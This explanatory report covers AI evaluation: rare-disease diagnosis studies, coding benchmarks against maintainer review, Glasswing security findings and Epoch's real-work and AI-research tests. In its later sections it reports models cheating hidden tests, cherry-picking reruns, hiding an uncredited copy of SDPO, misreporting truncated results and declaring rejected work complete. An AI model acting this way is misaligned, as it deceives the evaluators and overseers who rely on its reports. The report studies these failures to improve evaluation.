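GPT-4o took about five seconds and cost three cents per case. At that price, its list of suggestions could be worth having even if most are wrong, as long as one leads doctors to a test they would not otherwise have ordered.

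The comparison with physicians is less solid than the reported p-value of 0.001 suggests. The percentages correspond to 12 cases for GPT-4o and 5 for the physicians, and the test treated the physicians' rate as exact. The result of a paired test on the same 90 cases would depend on how many successes the two shared. The p-value would be about 0.02 if GPT-4o found all five of the physicians' diagnoses and seven more, and about 0.14 if they had none in common. The scoring may also have favored the models, since a model's list earned full credit if the right disease appeared anywhere on it, whereas the physicians' figure counts diagnoses they had made.

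Like any back-test, the study also leaves out patients who never receive a diagnosis.

### Accuracy on rarer diseases

Most tests of diagnostic AI use larger collections of solved cases and report *Recall@1*, the share of cases in which the system ranks the correct disease first. If the correct disease is ranked first for 40 patients out of 100 and second for the other 60, Recall@1 is 40%. Recall@10 is 100%, because it counts cases in which the correct disease is anywhere in the top ten.

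Someone still has to decide whether an answer matches the diagnosis. A model might name a general condition, for instance, when the answer key specifies one genetic subtype. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) report that two scorers in an earlier study of published hospital cases agreed on only 66% of their scores. Their own study, *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* of older tools, used software to match each answer to a standard catalog of diseases.

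*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 results from 15 studies. The average Recall@1 was 43.3%, but the results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular use. The pooled figure was 52.0% on a benchmark called RareBench and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, a collection of published case reports. Ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in a million, make up about 29% of the diseases in RareBench and 53% of those in the Phenopacket Store.

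Rarity is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If cases were spread evenly over the diseases, even a system that was always right about the more common diseases and always wrong about the ultra-rare ones would score only 23.5 points lower on the Phenopacket Store than on RareBench, because the share of ultra-rare diseases is 23.5 points higher there. The actual gap was 30 points. Part of it comes from differences between the systems, since two of the six RareBench results used extra help, such as searching medical sources. The best models without such help scored 32–46% on RareBench and 20–24% on the Phenopacket Store. The format of the cases matters too. A third benchmark, with one published case per disease, has about the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench, but models without help scored only 16–20% on it.

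Nguyen and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the results, and they found prevalence figures for only about half of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store. The link between rarity and accuracy is plausible but not well measured.

One of the studies they reviewed provides a more direct test, using MINT, a small model fine-tuned for the task. MINT's Recall@1 was 47.6% on diseases in its training data and 7.0% on diseases outside it. A system that looked up information instead reached only 13.8% on the unfamiliar diseases. Another fine-tuned model, RareSeek, fell from 68.4% on records from the institution that supplied its training data to 39.2% on RareBench. An organization that tested either fine-tuned model only on familiar cases would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on others.

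Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results at high risk of bias. For 18 of them, a model might have seen the test cases or their answers during training. Such leakage usually inflates scores, perhaps most for well-known diseases, so it could widen the apparent gap between well-known and unfamiliar diseases.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduced this risk by using 158 hospital records that had never been public. The best of seven models, OpenAI's o1-preview, included the right blood disease in its top ten for 70.3% of patients. All the models did worse on the same four diseases. With one exception, the diseases they handled well had many more publications about them. Patient records for the four also contained fewer of the terms that point to a diagnosis. A disease can therefore be hard for a model both because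 little has been written about it and because patients' records contain few clues to it.

### DeepRare and the meaning of expert agreement

Exomiser, an established program for diagnosing rare diseases, compares a patient's symptoms with a database of known diseases and can also use genetic data. Reese and colleagues gave it and seven language models the symptoms from 5,213 published cases. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model, o1-preview. The gap was wider when ten guesses were allowed, with Exomiser at 58.5% and o1-preview at 36.8%. Some of the researchers had helped develop Exomiser, but the scoring was automatic, which left them little room to favor it. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, and none had access to outside tools.

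*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (*Nature*, 2026) describes DeepRare, which combines a language model with more than 40 specialized tools and current medical sources. Using only patients' symptoms, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in an average of 57.2% of cases (Recall@1). On 168 cases that also included genetic data, it did so in 69.1%, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser, a difference of about 22 patients. Giving a model tools and sources may therefore be enough to outperform the older software, although the two studies used different cases and inputs.

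DeepRare's accuracy also varied with the source of the cases. Nguyen and colleagues report that its Recall@1 ranged from 29% on cases from hospital records to 73% on cases uploaded by scientists. The hospital set covers 355 diseases, while the scientists' set covers only 74.

The *Nature* paper also reports that experts agreed with 95.4% of the system's reasoning chains, which link each proposed diagnosis to medical evidence. But the system's first choice was wrong in about three or four cases out of ten, so experts can evidently approve the reasoning far more often than the diagnosis is correct.

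Suppose a patient has weak muscles and an irregular heartbeat. The system proposes disease A and cites a real paper showing that A causes both. An expert can confirm that the paper exists, that it supports the claim, and that the inference is reasonable. The diagnosis is still wrong if the patient has disease B, which causes the same symptoms. Checking the citations is valuable because it exposes invented evidence, but it can't reveal evidence for B that the system never mentioned. It may take a further test or the later course of the illness to tell the two diseases apart.

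### How AI suggestions change physicians' answers

An AI's diagnosis normally reaches the patient through a physician, who may reject a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one. Two experiments measured how AI suggestions changed physicians' answers on cases with known diagnoses.

In the first study, Yu and colleagues had 28 physicians each diagnose five patients from blood-disease records. They answered first alone, then after seeing a list of ten diagnoses from OpenAI's o1, and finally after seeing its reasoning. Recently trained doctors and specialists in other fields improved significantly, and their scores no longer differed significantly from those of blood specialists. The blood specialists, who had started with high scores, did not improve significantly.

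When the AI's list left out the right disease, physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the reasoning did not help. The statistical link between the list including the right disease and physicians improving was very strong, but part of it follows from the definition of improvement, which required a correct final diagnosis that a wrong list could hardly supply. A better measure of harm would be how often physicians gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong list, but the analysis counted those cases together with answers that did not change. Physicians did rate the wrong lists as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they noticed a problem at the time.

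The second experiment found no harm at all. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, gave 42 orthopedic physicians 40 short case descriptions, each of a different disease. The physicians diagnosed every case alone, then again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose first choice was right in 36 of the 40 cases. Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among mid-career physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior ones. The 1,680 pairs of answers changed as follows:

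| Before and after seeing the AI's suggestions | Pairs of answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 808 | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 435 | 25.9% |
| Wrong both times | 437 | 26.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | 0% |

The fact that no physician changed a right answer to a wrong one is only limited reassurance, because the AI's first choice was wrong in just four cases. Only in those cases was a physician with the right answer at risk of being misled. With 42 physicians, the four cases account for at most 168 answers, so at least 640 of the 808 answers that stayed right were on cases where the AI's first choice was also right. The four cases may have been difficult for physicians too, so that few had a right answer to lose.

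By the same figures, physicians often failed to use good advice. Even if all 168 final answers on those four cases were wrong, another 269 wrong answers came from cases where the AI's first choice was correct. As in much of the general research on AI advice, people with the AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

Li and colleagues urge caution because the physicians saw the same cases twice on one day. No comparison group answered twice without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. The case descriptions were also tidier than real records because the team had written them to a common template.

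Both experiments tested whether AI can help physicians reach diagnoses that other specialists had already made. Such help could matter a great deal to patients who have not yet reached the right specialist. The experiments provide weaker evidence about the 376 unsolved cases, where the specialists reviewing the AI's proposals had no established answer to compare them with.

### The trial nobody has run

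None of the 15 studies that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed had tested a system prospectively, on patients whose diagnoses were still unknown. The second part of Yu and colleagues' study also used cases with known diagnoses, though they call it prospective because they recruited physicians for it. OpenAI calls for multi-hospital studies comparing AI-assisted reanalysis with standard practice. These would measure diagnostic yield, the time taken to find a candidate, clinicians' effort, false leads, cost and effects on care.

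Such a trial could randomly assign undiagnosed patients to ordinary reanalysis or reanalysis with AI. Both groups would need equally up-to-date databases. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the benefits of advances in genetics for benefits of the AI. The specialists who classify the variants should not know which group a patient is in or how confident the AI was.

The trial would have to be large because few such patients receive a diagnosis. If ordinary reanalysis solved 5% of cases, the trial would need about 430 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 10%, and about 2,200 in each to have the same chance of detecting an increase to 7%.

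A higher yield alone would not show that the AI was worth using. The researchers would also need to log every proposal and the hours spent on it, so that they could count the false leads. To find out what the AI missed, they could pay for further tests on a random sample of the patients for whom it found nothing. One option is RNA sequencing, which can show whether a variant disrupts how a gene works. Without such a sample, the trial would have the same verification bias as any study that checks only what an AI flags.

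Effects on care are harder to score. A diagnosis may lead to treatment or end years of testing, but a wrong one may stop the search too early. Kyra, one of the 18 patients in the OpenAI study, learned after nearly 20 years that she had a form of myofibrillar myopathy, an incurable muscle disease. "At the very least it's nice to have a name," she told ABC News. If a trial counted only changes in treatment, her diagnosis would score zero.

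Researchers could also test the model on the 358 cases that remain unsolved. They could seal its original proposals, with their dates and confidence scores, and compare them with any diagnoses that specialists later reach without seeing them. Collecting enough diagnoses could take years, but the test would use patients whose diagnoses nobody knew when the model made its proposals.

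## Field studies of large codebases and research work

Software is easier to check than a diagnosis in one respect, because anyone can run it. Developers check it with a *test suite*, a set of small programs that call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A suite usually runs in minutes and works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Researchers also usually use test suites to measure how well AI writes code, so many claims about AI-written code depend on what tests can detect.

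### What passing the tests means

Suppose an AI agent has to repair a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. It submits this *patch*, or proposed change:

`def is_leap(year): return year % 4 == 0`

The patch treats a year as a leap year if `year % 4`, the remainder after dividing by 4, is 0. It passes the project's three tests, which check that 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 2023 is not. But century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so the patch is wrong about 1900 and 2100. If the software handles only current dates, it will give no wrong answer until 2100.

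A fourth test would have caught this mistake, but no test suite can cover every possible input. A function of two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. A passing result is therefore a *proxy score*, an easily obtained measure used in place of ground truth.

Tests often miss security flaws because attackers look for inputs that the programmer never considered. A function that sends users the file they name may work for every ordinary name but send a password file to someone who types a path leading out of the intended folder. Tests also reveal little about design. If a patch copies the same 50 lines into six places, the program works, but whoever changes those lines later has to find all six copies.

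### Would maintainers accept the patches?

*Maintainers*, the people who look after an open-source project, review each patch before they merge it into the main code. Their review is a stricter standard than the project's tests. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes an early comparison of the two standards. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects without seeing the tests. People had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

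The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core logic wrong. The staff estimated that repairing each of these four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a person had needed for the whole task.

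A larger study followed in March 2026. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects to review 296 patches by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems that people had already fixed. For each problem, one group of tests checks that the patch works and another checks that it breaks nothing else. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI.

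The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. METR also submitted 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

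Dividing in this way assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, the share of good patches *g* satisfies

0.34 = 0.68g + 0.10(1 − g)

and *g* is only 41%. The baseline is also uncertain by about 13 percentage points because it comes from just 47 patches. On average, the models' test scores were 24 points above their adjusted acceptance rates. With a baseline of 55%, near the bottom of its range, the gap would still be about 16 points.

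Many of the rejected patches had only stylistic faults or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem, even though they passed every test. The choice of standard also changes estimates of how long a task AI can handle. Judged by the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. The figure was about 8 minutes when based on the maintainers' judgment, though METR warns that these estimates are rough.

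METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI models. But each model had one attempt and no feedback, which put it at a disadvantage because human contributors usually revise their work. METR suspects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. Newer models have replaced all five, so the rejection rate is probably out of date. The gap between the two standards appeared in all three projects, which is a reason to check which standard a newer score is based on.

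Reviewing and repairing patches can use up the time that AI saves. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. Such effects have since become harder to measure because many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, as METR (2026) noted in a February progress report. If three agents each finish a task in the same hour, the measured time is an hour per task, but the developer has spent only 20 minutes on each.

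### When the tests are at fault

Tests can also reject correct work. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that 5–10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve. One cause, according to an OpenAI audit of coding benchmarks, is that developers write the tests in a patch to confirm that particular change, so the tests can be too strict for other valid solutions. If a problem description asks for an error message and the test expects the original author's exact wording, a correct patch can fail.

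In the 2026 merge study, tests wrongly passed patches much more often than they wrongly failed them. Maintainers reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. METR did not choose these patches at random, but the result suggests that overly strict tests do not explain its main finding.

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. On another task, it obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. METR could adjust only for the cheating it detected, so any it missed would have counted as success.

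### Code with a reference and code without one

Some programming tasks come with a complete reference to check the work against. Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of an old video game, for example, already have the finished program. They can compile their version into machine instructions and compare the result with the original byte by byte. An exact match means that the new code behaves like the old code on every input, bugs included. An AI agent can test thousands of versions this way without asking a person to judge any of them. People still have to judge whether the code is readable, because a match doesn't show that.

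A company that rewrites an old system in a new programming language has a slightly weaker reference, the old system itself. It can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, but the comparison covers only the inputs it tries.

A new system has no such reference. Its tests are based on someone's idea of what the system should do, so if an AI writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. An AI that thought every fourth year was a leap year might write a test that treats 1900 as a leap year, and its faulty function would pass.

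Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified contain only problems that people have already solved and written tests for. METR also selected the tasks in its 2025 study for their tests, and it cautions that they may have been more clearly defined than typical work. High scores on such tasks are therefore weaker evidence of how well an AI can build systems that nobody has built before.

### Proving that a program is correct

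*Formal verification* replaces a sample of tests with a proof, which a proof assistant such as Lean can check. The proof shows that the code meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what it should do. For the leap-year function, the specification could be:

For every year *y*, is_leap(*y*) is true exactly when 4 divides *y* and 100 does not, or when 400 divides *y*.

Nobody could prove this for the faulty patch, because 2100 is a counterexample. A valid proof covers every input, including any an attacker might choose. Verification is therefore especially useful for claims such as "this program never reads memory outside its own area", where a single exception may be enough for an attack.

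Writing the proofs has traditionally taken a lot of work. The 2009 verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, required about 200,000 lines of proof for roughly 8,700 lines of C code. AI can now do much of this work, as it has done in mathematics.

The specification is harder to automate because someone has to decide what the program should do. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The leap-year specification is nearly as long as the code, and a person who forgot the rule about centuries could leave it out of both. For a large business system, nobody may have written down all the rules.

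Even with a good specification, a proof usually assumes that the hardware works as designed. It also provides no evidence about how easy the program is to use or maintain unless someone can express those qualities formally.

### Thousands of reported flaws, few recorded fixes

In security research, AI finds possible errors faster than people can confirm and fix them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic reports some of the findings to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them.

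Garrity (2026) analyzed the figures in September for the security company VulnCheck, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. VulnCheck repeated the analysis in November, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
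| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |

Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in about two months but only 15 fixes. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that 4,866 other flaws were reported to maintainers.

Confirming the flaws is the first bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. Maintainers then have to understand each confirmed flaw, repair it and make sure the repair doesn't break anything.

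Anthropic's claimed true positive rate, the share of findings that are real flaws, had reached 94.2% by November. VulnCheck questions how this figure treats duplicates and withdrawn findings. The figure also excludes findings that nobody has assessed. If 94% of the 6,000 reviewed findings were real and nothing were known about the other 23,000, the share of real flaws among all 29,000 could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. That share would probably be near the top of the range if reviewers had picked findings at random, but it could be much lower if they had started with the most promising ones.

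Whether a report counts as valid also depends on who judges it. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security vulnerabilities. Some of those 19 may still describe real bugs, and curl may not be typical. But for the people who have to act on the reports, the useful share was well below 94%.

The ledger probably understates the number of fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and quietly repair. Anthropic also didn't update the ledger between May and September, so the dates when fixes appear in it may not match when they were made. VulnCheck itself counted 442 CVEs (entries in a public catalog of known vulnerabilities) that credit Anthropic. Such entries usually appear once a fix is available, which suggests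 that developers have fixed more than 217 flaws.

VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. This is weak evidence that the others were unimportant, because a count of exploited flaws excludes those that developers fixed before attackers learned of them.

### Errors that nobody has found

Working software can hide serious faults for years. Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* that the issues, spread over 25 projects, included protections that had been off without anyone noticing. A program with a disabled protection still works normally for ordinary users, so they have no reason to report a problem.

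Defect records have the same limitation, because they contain only the defects that someone found. For example, a company's AI-written code might have 100 serious bugs, and its human-written code, of the same length, might have 80. Its programmers know the human code well and might find half of its bugs, but only a quarter of those in the AI code, which nobody has read closely. The records would then show 40 bugs in the human code and 25 in the AI code, making the AI code look better even though it has more bugs.

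One way to estimate the missing errors comes from biologists who count wild animals. Two reviewers search the same code separately. If the first finds *a* bugs, the second finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

N = a × b / m

If one reviewer finds 40 bugs, a second finds 30, and 12 are common to both, the estimated total is 100. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 40, or 30%, so her 30 bugs should be about 30% of the total. Together they found 58 different bugs, which leaves about 42 undiscovered.

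The formula assumes that the reviewers' chances of finding a bug are independent and that all bugs are equally easy to find. If both notice the same obvious bugs and miss the same subtle ones, their lists will overlap more. If 20 bugs were on both lists, the reviewers would have found 50 in all, and the estimated total would fall to 60. Only 10 bugs would seem to remain, even if the true total were still 100. Two AI reviewers are likely to have this problem, so a person and an AI, or an AI and a program that tries random inputs, would make a better pair.

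### Grading research work by hand

Research rarely has a test suite, so Epoch AI graded AI output by the standard it applies to its own employees. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A task's score is the share of items on a grading list that the work satisfies. At 100%, Epoch would consider the task safe to automate.

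The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. The items a model gets right may also be the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities, which someone who read only its conclusions could have believed.

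Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. The models also ranked their own output above better human work, so they would have been poor graders.

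A single index can hide different strengths. For the previous pair of models, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. That pair did equally well on Epoch's real work, so a near tie on the index accompanied a tie in October and a large gap in November.

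The size of the November gap is uncertain because hand grading limits how many tasks Epoch can include. If the difference between two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the margin of error on the average difference across 11 tasks would be about 15 points.

The tasks also don't represent all of Epoch's work. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks once AI can do them keeps the test difficult, but the scores then understate AI's performance on the whole job.

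### Inventing a training method

In a separate test in October, Epoch asked whether AI could make a research discovery that people had recently made (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialized chips to invent a better training technique. It then compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper was too recent for either model to have seen, and neither had internet access.

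On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains from outside the rules, the figure was 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can produce a good score by chance. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention its own. Both write-ups described their mechanisms at length, though the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

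A useless method can show an impressive gain if it is run many times and only the best score is reported. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 10 runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Running the chosen version again and reporting only the new score would remove this advantage. But readers wouldn't know to ask for that unless the write-up mentioned the reruns, so Epoch's researchers had to check the work behind each result.

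Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but fell short of the paper's results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial copy of SDPO but did not mention the method in its write-up. Epoch's researchers recognized the source because they knew the paper and could see that the model had searched the code for "SDPO". A reviewer who had only the write-up might have credited the model with a new idea.

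This test covered one invention, and other research problems may suit AI better. A related study gave agents the central questions of papers that were not yet public, and the researchers who had written the papers rejected the agents' results. R&D World reports that one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the work again. Another spent its full $3,000 budget in just over two days and left about 100 hours unused. Repeating one experiment with different agent software reproduced nearly all the failures, so the original software was probably not the main cause.

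Evaluators can use unpublished papers as something close to a reference answer for open-ended research, because the people judging the AI's work have already spent months on the same question. But each paper is useful for this only until developers train new models on it.
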